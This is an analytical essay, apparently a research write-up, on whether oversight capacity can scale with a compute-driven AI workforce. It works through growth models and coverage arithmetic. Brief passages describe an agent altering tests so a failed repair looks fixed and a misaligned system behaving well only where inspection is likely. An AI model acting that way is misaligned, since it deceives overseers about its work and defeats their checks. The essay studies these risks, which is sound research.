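# Can Oversight Capacity Scale as Fast as an Accumulable AI Workforce?

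## What it means for oversight to keep pace with AI labor

Overseeing AI work means checking whether it is correct and as intended, and having the power to correct or stop it. Both people and other AI systems do this checking. Whether oversight can keep pace is a question of economics as well as engineering, because a company can expand the work its AI systems do far faster than any employer can train people. If checking grows more slowly than the work, the extra work has to wait or go ahead without proper review.

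Most of the work at issue comes from agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps without step-by-step instruction. The total work of all running agents makes up an AI workforce. Its size depends mainly on compute, the chips and data centers that run the models.

### Why AI labor can multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call labor accumulable when "the stock can be increased by reinvestment of output". Machines have always had this property. A bakery, for example, can spend its profits on a second oven. Human labor isn't accumulable because a baker hired by the bakery usually leaves another job, and the total supply of bakers grows only with population and training.

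AI labor behaves like the oven. A company sells the work of its agents and spends part of the revenue on compute. The added compute runs more agents, and their work brings in more revenue. A new agent needs no apprenticeship, since it is one more running copy of a model that already exists. In the equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use, with $N$ for the stock of workers, human and digital together,

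$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{s f Y}{\bar{c}} - \delta N$$

Here $Y$ is output, $s$ is the share of output saved and invested, $f$ is the share of that investment that goes to AI, $\bar{c}$ is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and $\delta$ is the rate at which the stock wears out. At their rough 2023 figure of $15,000 for $\bar{c}$, a billion dollars of investment would add about 67,000 workers. That figure assumes software as efficient as the human brain, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which capital serves as labor alongside a fixed human workforce, and Restrepo (2025) concludes that growth eventually follows the expansion of compute.

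OpenAI also describes this loop. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote, "Revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concludes that compute drives revenue, but the fact that both rose together can't establish that. Revenue also pays for only part of the growth. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships as other sources of funding.

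Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about $9.9 billion, or 58% of that, on compute and infrastructure, according to a Chinese business news report on the company's filing (财经网, *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元*, 2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that it spent $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this money serves existing customers, so it doesn't enlarge the AI workforce. The loop between revenue and compute is also uneven. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports slower revenue growth and a return to an operating loss, due in large part to $5 billion of short-term compute purchases.

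Growth in the leading developers' compute also faces longer-term limits. World capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

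Still, AI labor can grow much faster than human labor. The human population cannot double in a year, whereas the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. AI work can also grow faster than the chips that run it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The equivalent number of workers is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, by dividing the text OpenAI's models could process in a day by the amount a person's working day would require. The estimate covers only tasks that AI systems can already do.

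### What oversight consists of

The most familiar form of oversight is reviewing finished work, as when a programmer reads the code an agent has written or an editor checks an agent's report against the sources. The effort grows with the number and difficulty of the pieces to review.

In monitoring, a person or another AI system follows the agent's actions as it works and can interrupt them, which matters when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. A monitor has to keep up with the agent's speed and handle every step, including the many that never appear in the final product.

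Auditors examine the model itself by putting it through test situations, studying its internal workings or looking into how its developer trained it. One audit can cover every copy of a model, so its cost per unit of work falls as the number of copies rises. But a new model needs a new audit, and good behavior in a test is only indirect evidence of what a million copies will do in situations the auditors did not try.

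All three forms can be used to check for quality and for misaligned behavior. Checking for quality means asking whether the work is correct and fit for use. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) calls this evaluation and distinguishes it from execution, the production of a first version. Checking for misaligned behavior means asking whether the system is pursuing an aim that its developers or users did not intend. For example, an agent asked to repair a program that fails its tests might alter the tests instead. A reviewer who looks only at the test results would think the repair had worked, but a monitor that reads the agent's actions might notice that the tests had changed.

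Enough checking to measure the quality of AI work may reveal little about misalignment. If ordinary mistakes occur at a steady rate, a reviewer can inspect one piece of work in twenty, estimate the rate and decide whether it is tolerable. Customers will find some of the remaining mistakes. But a misaligned system might behave well wherever inspection is likely, and a single hidden act could do more harm than a thousand ordinary errors.

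### Coverage

The arithmetic of keeping pace needs three quantities. Oversight capacity, $C$, is the number of hours available for checking in a given period. Review load, $L$, is the number of hours that one unit of AI work requires if the check is to meet a stated standard. The amount of AI work is $V$, in whatever unit suits the case: finished documents, for instance, or agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of agent running time and measures activity, not useful output. Coverage is the share of the work that gets a check to the standard:

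$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C}{L \times V}$$

A ratio above one means spare capacity. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) uses this ratio to study patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI makes submissions easy to produce. Substantive review is possible only while $V \times L \le C$. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and measuring $L$ and $C$ is indeed the hard part, since the ratio is easy to calculate once they are known.

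Coverage holds steady only if capacity grows as fast as AI work and review load combined. With $g$ for the growth rate of each quantity, that means

$$1+g_C = (1+g_V)(1+g_L)$$

Suppose a company's agents produce 200 documents a week. Its reviewers have 100 hours, and a proper check takes 30 minutes, so coverage is 100%. A year later, AI work has tripled to 600 documents, while reviewer hours have risen by 20% to 120. If each check still takes 30 minutes, coverage falls to 40%. To keep it at 100%, reviewers would have to cut the time per document by 60%, to 12 minutes. Better tools may make a single cut of that size achievable, but if growth continues at the same rates, reviewers would need another 60% cut every year.

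| Year | Documents per week | Reviewer hours per week | Minutes available per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 600 | 120 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 144 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 173 | 1.9 |

The review needed for each piece of work could also increase. If agents take on longer and more unusual tasks and each piece needs 10% more checking, capacity would have to grow 3.3-fold to match a tripling of work. Better models wouldn't fully solve this, because, as Naito points out, part of the load is acting on what a review finds, and that part grows with the number of outputs an institution accepts, however accurate they are.

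Gan's version of the formula adds a share of checking, $m$, that machines can do at any volume. Let $m$ be 20%, and let human capacity cover half of the rest. Coverage is then $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60%. If the volume doubles and human capacity stays the same, coverage falls to 40%. Further doublings bring it closer to 20% but never below, because the mechanical checks keep up. If machines can do all the checking, coverage stays at 100% at any volume. Coverage at high volume therefore depends largely on how large $m$ is for the work in question, and on whether an AI system's judgment should count toward it.

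### Four ways to keep pace

An organization can add people, let AI do the checking, need less checking per unit of work, or slow the growth of AI work.

Adding people is the simplest remedy, but it is also the one that compound growth overtakes soonest. Naito calculates that if total load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. If load triples every year, the same formula gives a delay of less than eight months. To keep up permanently, the number of reviewers would have to grow at the same rate as the work. Gan adds that people may learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, so if AI takes over junior tasks, the supply of experienced reviewers would shrink some years later. Gan describes this prediction as untested.

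Using AI to do the checking makes oversight accumulable too, because the revenue that pays for more agents can also pay for more checkers. The main objection is that the checker and the agent may fail in the same ways. Measured coverage can then look stable while real coverage falls, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls "false confidence". Naito objects that when the person accountable for a result approves it by relying on an unverified checker, they have certified something nobody reviewed.

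Both have a partial answer. People can test the checker on a sample that includes planted errors, and the sample needed to estimate an error rate doesn't have to grow with the volume of work, so human effort could stay nearly flat. This depends on the checker's record on the sample holding for everything else, an assumption that looks weakest for misaligned behavior.

Automatic tests or clearer records of what an agent did may let a reviewer reach the same standard in less time, which lowers $L$. A reviewer who skims also saves time, but does so by lowering the standard, which reduces coverage as defined above. How much time can be saved without lowering the standard depends on the task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how far a machine can check the result. Routine bug fixes with good tests need almost no human effort, even as the task gets bigger. A standard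 report is easy for an agent to write, but a person still has to read it. Frontier research is the hardest case, because people must both work out what they want and judge whether they got it. Even with perfect automatic checks, they would still have to work out what they want.

The remaining option is to slow the growth of AI work. Naito favors this for institutions that must take whatever outsiders send them, and proposes capping the load admitted to review. A company that runs its own agents already controls the flow, and can run fewer agents to match the reviewers it has. Doing so reduces its output, which is a real deterrent if its competitors don't do the same.

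### Work held back and work left unchecked

When these remedies fall short, an organization that strictly requires review before release will hold output back. Either its backlog grows or it gives agents less work. Oversight is then a bottleneck because its slow growth limits the growth of total output, and a large AI workforce adds less than its size would suggest. The price of oversight may have the same effect. OpenAI counts oversight, retries and errors in the cost of a successful outcome, so expensive checking gives customers a reason to buy less AI work.

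Without such a rule, or with one that people quietly ignore, some output goes out with no review and some after only a glance. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

This failure can be hard to see from inside the organization. If 2% of 1,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they catch 16 and miss 4. If the volume triples at the same error rate and the strained reviewers catch only 40%, they catch 24 and miss 36. The organization's records show 50% more errors, while the number missed has risen ninefold.

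So the same shortage of oversight can lead to disappointing growth in one place and rapid growth in another, and a rapid rise in AI output is not evidence that checking has kept up. The law does not clearly determine which outcome occurs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and to detect and address anomalies, but, as Naito notes of such mandates, it does not specify how review capacity is to keep up with the volume of output. One company could have both problems at once if it holds back work whose quality its customers would complain about but lets through misaligned behavior, which they are less likely to notice.

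## Growth models with one input that cannot be accumulated

How much a shortage of oversight slows AI labor depends on what can replace oversight. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, usually with human labor as the scarce input and machines as the plentiful one. Much of their reasoning applies to oversight, with the important difference that a company can still produce something without oversight.

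### When machines can do all the work

Suppose that machines, including the computers that run AI, could do every kind of work. Trammell and Korinek write total output, $Y$, as

$$Y = AK + B\bar{L}$$

Here $K$ is the stock of machines, $\bar{L}$ is the fixed human workforce, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each is. People still add to output, but machines can produce without them. $A$ can be read as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If each machine can build one more in a year and owners reinvest 30% of output, the stock's growth rate approaches 30% a year, before allowing for wear. Output eventually grows at the same rate, and the share of income that goes to workers falls toward zero.

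The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that this result holds only if output is exactly proportional to the inputs that accumulate. If output rises even slightly less than proportionally, diminishing returns eventually set in. According to the same essay, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that new ideas can make up the shortfall. They find explosive growth even when output rises only as the 0.68 power of the accumulable inputs.

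A fixed input doesn't necessarily end rapid growth either. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, land is fixed in supply and earns 5% of income, yet full automation still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. Land limits growth so little in that example because its share of income is small and other inputs can partly replace it. An input that is harder to replace limits growth much more.

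### Adding a task that only people can do

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model output as a combination of many tasks, some that machines can do and some that only people can do. The effect of adding more machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work and buyers then use 2% more of it relative to human work, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe can't replace a missing right one.

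For two inputs, AI work $V$ and human work $H$, the standard formula is

$$Y = \left(a V^{\rho} + (1-a) H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $a$ is the weight on AI work. Take equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, which makes $\rho$ equal to −1. The formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{V} + \dfrac{0.5}{H}}$$

If human work is held at 1, output is 1 when AI work is 1, 1.82 when AI work is 10, and 1.98 when AI work is 100. By then the term $0.5/V$ is almost zero, and the human term alone keeps output below 2.

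At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula turns into $\sqrt{VH}$. At an elasticity of 2, it is $(0.5\sqrt{V} + 0.5\sqrt{H})^2$.

| AI work (human work = 1) | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Growing without limit | Never exceeds 2 | Grows as the square root of AI work | Approaches a quarter of AI work |

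If the elasticity of substitution between AI work and human input is below one, the fixed human input puts a ceiling on output. At one, output has no ceiling but grows at only about half the rate of AI work. Above one, output eventually grows in proportion to AI work, and the human contribution stops mattering, much as it does under full automation.

Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor today is no higher than one. That figure describes machines and workers across whole economies, so it is only a rough guide to the elasticity between AI work and the people who check it.

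In the model by Aghion and colleagues, automation can also raise the ceiling, because it lets the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the ceiling, because there are half as many of these tasks and each gets twice as much human work. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output can grow steadily without the economy ever becoming fully automated. In one of their simulations, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income along this path, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

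When AI work grows quickly, the share of human-only tasks has to shrink quickly too. For the ceiling to triple every year at an elasticity of 0.5, that share would have to fall by about 42% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that if the human-only share of tasks in AI research shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up more and more of the effective cost of research and eventually set its pace, however fast the rest improves.

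### How tight the limit is

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce tasks weak links, since total output can't exceed what the weakest of them allows. They ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of costs, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

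With $s$ and $\sigma$ both at one half, this gives 2, the ceiling in the example above. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly half of what the United States now pays for labor, would raise output by less than a fifth. Even if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. If human oversight were that last 5%, no amount of compute could remove these limits.

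Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates suggest that automating more tasks matters more than improving the machines already in use. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output not explained by the quantity of machines and workers) up to 2023, even with machines improving at their actual pace. The figure falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1. It also depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when industries had automated each task.

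Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a simpler example from Jones. An ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, and the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower case, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks look the same for 75 years. Healthy growth in AI output over the next decade would therefore be weak evidence that oversight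 will not hit a hard limit later.

### Replies from those who expect explosive growth

Many who expect explosive growth accept that bottlenecks exist but think they will be overcome quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, in which advances in one field of research help the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. This result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore partly about speed, since both sides expect growth to take off if machines take over the remaining tasks soon enough.

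A second reply, made in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), is that firms have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks first, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks together. The essay also suggests treating digital workers as a separate input whose stock grows through investment, and allowing people and AI to do a task jointly, so that better AI makes people more productive at the scarce tasks too. This last suggestion fits oversight well, because a reviewer with good tools can check more. The essay offers these ideas as possible extensions but does not model them.

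Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that after 2030 most weak links will be in things like energy and few in human labor. Some jobs, such as caring for people with dementia, may resist automation, but an expanding industrial company doesn't need them. That argument is less persuasive for oversight, because every additional agent a company runs adds work that somebody may need to check.

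Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but they think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate. A legal requirement that a person approve certain decisions would create a weak link, however capable AI became.

### Oversight as the scarce input

Applying these models to oversight requires using the formula twice. The first use combines AI work, $V$, and oversight capacity, $C$, to give output. The second combines AI checking effort, $M$, and human checking effort, $H$, to give $C$. Compute can increase $V$ and $M$, but $H$ stays fixed.

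Suppose a company always spends the same share of its compute on AI oversight, so AI work and AI oversight grow together. All quantities start at 1 and have equal weights, and the elasticity of substitution between AI work and oversight is 0.5. After compute has grown a hundredfold, the outcome depends on how well AI overseers can replace human ones.

| Elasticity between AI and human oversight | Oversight capacity | Oversight per unit of AI work | Output |
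|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2% of the starting level | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 18.2 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 30% | 46.4 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, oversight capacity can never exceed 2, so output can never exceed 4. Spending a larger share of compute on AI checking would not help much, because human overseers are the scarce input. At an elasticity of one, more AI checking does help, but with diminishing returns. If AI work grew tenfold, AI checking would have to grow a hundredfold to keep the original amount of oversight per unit of AI work, and checking would soon take most of the compute.

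A fixed share of compute lets oversight eventually grow as fast as AI work only if the elasticity is above one. Even then, oversight per unit of AI work may settle below its starting level. At an elasticity of 2, it settles at a quarter of that level. To restore the starting level, the company would have to quadruple the AI checking it does for each unit of AI work.

These elasticities can change over time. Jones and Tonetti note that the overall elasticity between machines and workers changes when tasks move from one to the other. A company whose AI overseers only assist people today may have overseers that replace people in five years, which would move it to a different row of the table.

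The closest published parallel is a model by Mookherjee and Ray, which Trammell and Korinek summarize. In the model, robots can fully replace people in making goods, but making the robots takes both machines and labor. If only people can supply that labor, and machines are a poor substitute for it, output still reaches a ceiling because human labor limits robot production. The ceiling disappears only if robots can help make robots and a unit of robot labor spent this way yields more than one new unit.

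AI overseers may be in the same position, because they could take over reviewing from people, but someone has to test and correct them. If that work grows with the volume of checking, people remain the limit, unless tests on a fixed sample prove reliable enough. AI systems could also check the overseers, but this removes the limit only if an hour of trustworthy AI oversight spent checking other overseers produces more than an hour of trustworthy oversight.

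### Whether AI will take over oversight too

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that human bottlenecks cannot last once AI can do every kind of work. Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, or the value of one more unit rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount as the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics and decision making, and his examples of supplementary work include hospitality and judicial work.

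Either people or computers can do each kind of work, which Restrepo labels $\omega$:

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of work done, $L$ is human labor, $Q$ is compute, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. Suppose only people do some bottleneck task while everything else expands. The value of one more unit of that task rises until it exceeds the value of $\alpha$ units of compute, at which point using computers for the task becomes worthwhile. As long as $\alpha$ is finite and compute keeps growing, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, though it may leave some supplementary work to people.

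Restrepo assumes AI systems that need no human input or guidance, so he does not address whether anyone must oversee them. But checking is also work, so his argument can still be applied to it, with an answer that depends on why a person does the checking.

Some checks, such as judging whether an unfamiliar research plan is sound, need people only because AI can't yet do them well. For these, $\alpha$ is infinite today but may become finite as AI improves. Restrepo's argument would then apply, and the shortage would be temporary.

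The bottleneck could still last a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) works through an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. If compute grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If compute triples every year, the gap is about 15 years. These figures are rough and concern physical labor, but they illustrate how long a bottleneck can last. Oversight faces a further delay because people need good evidence that an AI system can do a check before they can rely on it.

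Other checks count only if a person does them. A law may require a named official to approve a decision, or citizens may insist that people decide what AI systems should value. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand for "human oversight as the ultimate arbiter of values for AI alignment". More compute cannot make an AI system's approval count as a person's, so $\alpha$ stays infinite for these checks.

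In the similar case of therapy, Restrepo argues that patients may value the human touch, but an AI therapist with enough compute could be so much better that few would insist on a person. This is plausible where people mainly care about the result. It is weaker where a check exists so that someone can answer for the decision, because a better decision doesn't provide that person.

If growth required such approvals, they would be a permanent bottleneck. Bara shows that workers then keep a positive share of income however much compute there is. If the approvals are instead supplementary, as Restrepo supposes judicial work to be, their number can stay the same while AI work multiplies. The economy then keeps growing, and the share of AI work that a person has approved falls toward zero.

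People might avoid both outcomes by approving rules instead of individual pieces of work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes this as anticipatory oversight, in which people decide, before a system runs or between runs, what it may do. One rule can govern any number of actions, which removes much of the pressure on human time. A person or another AI system still has to check that the agents follow the rule.

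### Oversight can be skipped

A growth model with a human ceiling describes oversight only if someone refuses to release or accept unchecked work. Code still runs when nobody has checked it, whereas a factory stops without electricity. The standard illustration of a weak link, as Conversable Economist recounts, is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose O-ring seals gave the theory its name. The shuttle needed those seals to fly, but it could fly without anyone inspecting them.

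*Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) treats AI capacity as a complement to the human reviewers who ship its output, and their limited reviewing capacity constrains production. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, AI work adds to effective labor only to the extent that it can be verified, though the paper also accounts for the possibility that people abandon or game verification.

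A company that is free to skip review faces a different calculation. Suppose each unit of AI work is worth 1 when it is correct, a share $p$ of units is faulty, and each fault costs $d$. Releasing everything unchecked then yields

$$V(1 - pd)$$

If 2% of units are faulty and each fault costs 10, releasing 100 units of AI work without review yields 80. The same amount of AI work yielded 1.98 in the first example with an elasticity of 0.5, because human work limited output. Skipping review is far more profitable here, and the advantage grows with the volume of work. But if faults are rare and disastrous, with one unit in a thousand faulty and each fault costing 2,000, the company loses an average of 100 by releasing the same 100 units. It may still release them if customers or the public bear most of the damage, or if it does not know the damage per fault, $d$.

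Better AI can make reviewers more tempted to skip checks. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Bastani and Cachon on the cost of keeping reviewers attentive. As errors become rarer, reviewers spend more of their effort on work that turns out to be correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. A company may respond by keeping its reviewers but getting little review from them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* says that a person who approves outputs as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". The number of recorded approvals can then grow as fast as AI work without a matching growth in oversight.

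Skipping oversight also weakens two of the arguments that the shortage will end on its own. In Restrepo's model, people automate a bottleneck because it becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Companies that direct research at their bottlenecks do so for the same reason. But a company that can go without oversight doesn't need to pay more for it as it becomes scarce, so it has less reason to invest in AI overseers. The shortage could persist even when AI could in principle do the checking.

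For similar reasons, a human bottleneck offers less protection than it might seem to. Trammell and Korinek suggest that models in which human labor keeps a significant share of income "should give us comfort" about the risk from AI, because AI systems that still need people can't easily control resources without them. That is reasonable if the remaining human work is something like physical labor, which AI systems would need in order to proceed, but not if it is oversight, which they could proceed without.

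Liability, insurance or regulation could restore the bottleneck by making a company pay for the harm its unchecked work causes. AI output would then grow more slowly at first, and the rising price of oversight would give companies a reason to develop better AI overseers. These measures work better for failures that show up quickly and have a clear source than for hidden misbehavior.

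## A growth model in which people must verify AI work

Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026, models a shortage of oversight directly. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the work people do. In the model, companies can release unverified work, some of which does damage. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* summarizes the conclusion for MIT Sloan, where Catalini is a research scientist: AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, which limits how much of AI's benefit the economy can realize. The equations are simple enough to work through by hand, and they only partly support that conclusion.

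### The cost of doing a task and the cost of verifying it

The model lines up all tasks from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate at 0 and the hardest at 1. A task's position on the line is $i$. With $Q$ for the stock of compute, the cost of having AI do the task is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{Q}$$

Companies give a task to AI when this cost is below the human wage, $w$. As compute grows, every task eventually meets that condition. The cost of verifying the result is

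$$c_H(i) = \frac{w \, t(i)}{S}$$

Here $t(i)$ is the feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. $S$ is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert judge the work without waiting for the outcome. Catalini and colleagues include the delay, which is separate from inspection time, because whoever approves the work stays responsible until the result is known, even if reading it took ten minutes.

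People verify a task only if the check costs less than a budget, $B$, the most anyone will pay for it. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share, $s_v$, is the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people and that people can afford to verify.

Suppose the wage is 1, each task's feedback delay equals its position $i$ on the line, the verification budget is half the wage, and experience is 1. Verifying task $i$ then costs $i$, so people can afford to verify the half of tasks below 0.5. More compute doesn't change that share.

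| Compute | Tasks AI does more cheaply | Tasks people can afford to verify | Measurability gap | Automated but unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | −0.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

In this example, the tasks that are easy to automate are also quick to verify. If the delays are reversed, so that the easiest tasks to automate have the slowest feedback, then at a compute level of 0.5 AI does the lower half of the line and people can verify only the upper half. The gap is still zero, but people can verify none of the work AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger lies in tasks that are automated but unverified, and they use the gap as a rough proxy for them. It is a good proxy only when automation reaches the quickly checked tasks first. That has been roughly true so far, with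 code and short summaries among the early uses.

### How experience and alignment change

Two further equations describe what happens over time. Experience grows when people do routine work, $T_w$, or practice in simulations, $T_p$, and it fades at a rate $\delta$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = T_w + T_p - \delta S$$

Alignment, $\tau$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems follow human intent. Time spent on oversight, $T_o$, raises it. The measurability gap, $\Delta m$, wears it down whenever the gap is positive, at a speed set by the drift sensitivity, $\eta$:

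$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = (1-\tau)\,T_o - \eta\,\Delta m\,\tau$$

The three uses of time can't add up to more than 1, which stands for all human time. With steady inputs, alignment settles at

$$\tau^* = \frac{T_o}{T_o + \eta\,\Delta m}$$

In the earlier example, the gap is 0.5 once AI does every task. If drift sensitivity is 1 and people spend 20% of their time on oversight, alignment settles at 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Even if they spend all their time on oversight, it reaches only 0.67. Raising experience from 1 to 1.6 lets people verify 80% of tasks, which shrinks the gap to 0.2 and raises alignment to 0.5 with the same 20% of human time.

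Unverified work does harm in proportion to its volume, $V$, and to how poorly aligned it is:

$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)V$$

Catalini and colleagues call $X$ a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, and this one enters the economy disguised as useful output. Their examples include software that passes its tests but contains a security flaw, and a trading system with steady profits that depend on a hidden risk. If society will tolerate harm only up to a risk budget $\bar{X}$, AI work has to stay below

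$$V \le \frac{\bar{X}}{(1-\tau)(1-s_v)}$$

The last column below gives this limit for a risk budget of 1. The bottom row shows what happens if experience falls to 0.4 because people lose routine work and nothing replaces it.

| Time on oversight | Experience | Measurability gap | Long-run alignment | Most AI work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
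| 20% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

These limits are low given how fast AI work can grow. If AI work triples every year and the risk budget stays the same, the product $(1-\tau)(1-s_v)$ has to fall by two-thirds every year. The 60% rise in experience would offset about 14 months of such growth. Nothing in the market enforces the limit. In the model, a company spends more on verification when it is liable for more of the harm and when it deploys more AI work, and less when its systems are better aligned. Without liability, its verification budget falls to the minimum.

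The second row of the table isn't sustainable, because if people spend all their time on oversight, nobody practices and experience falls to zero. The gap then widens to 1 and alignment falls to 0.5. The third row is sustainable if experience fades at a rate of 0.5. Maintaining an experience of 1.6 then takes 80% of human time, which is the share left after oversight.

At that rate, alignment is 0.5 however people divide all their time between oversight and practice. But more practice raises the verifiable share, so the model's limit on AI work rises as people spend less time on oversight. The limit is 10 when they spend 20% of their time on oversight and 200 when they spend 1%.

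This odd result arises because, in the equations, whether people verify a task depends only on whether a single check is affordable. Once it is, the model counts all such work as verified, however many agents there are. In the terms of the coverage formula, the model has a price for review but no limit on oversight capacity. Catalini and colleagues write that reviewers will have to sample as volume grows, and that past some point more deployment lowers the verified share. But their core equations leave this out and so probably understate the problem of volume.

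The example also holds the wage fixed while experience rises, though experts usually cost more. If wages rise as the 1.5 power of experience, raising experience to 1.6 makes every check about 26% more expensive, and the share of tasks people can afford to verify falls from 50% to 40%. The paper calls this possibility a verification cost disease. More experience then helps only where expertise is plentiful enough to stay affordable.

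The other assumption is that alignment decays by itself. With no oversight and a gap of 0.5, alignment halves every 1.4 periods, but the growth model has no defined period length and no estimate of drift sensitivity. A finished AI model doesn't change just because nobody is checking its work. Drift would have to come from later training, for instance on the unverified output of earlier systems, or from using the AI model in situations it wasn't trained for. Both could happen, but not necessarily at a steady rate.

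### Whether verification caps the value of AI

Catalini and colleagues describe production as strictly bounded by the verifiable share. Their production function does not contain such a bound. With $K$ for capital, $H$ for human steering and verification (experience multiplied by time) and $M$ for measurable work, output is

$$Y = A K^{\phi} \left(H^{1-\alpha} M^{\alpha}\right)^{1-\phi}, \qquad M = T_w + s_v V$$

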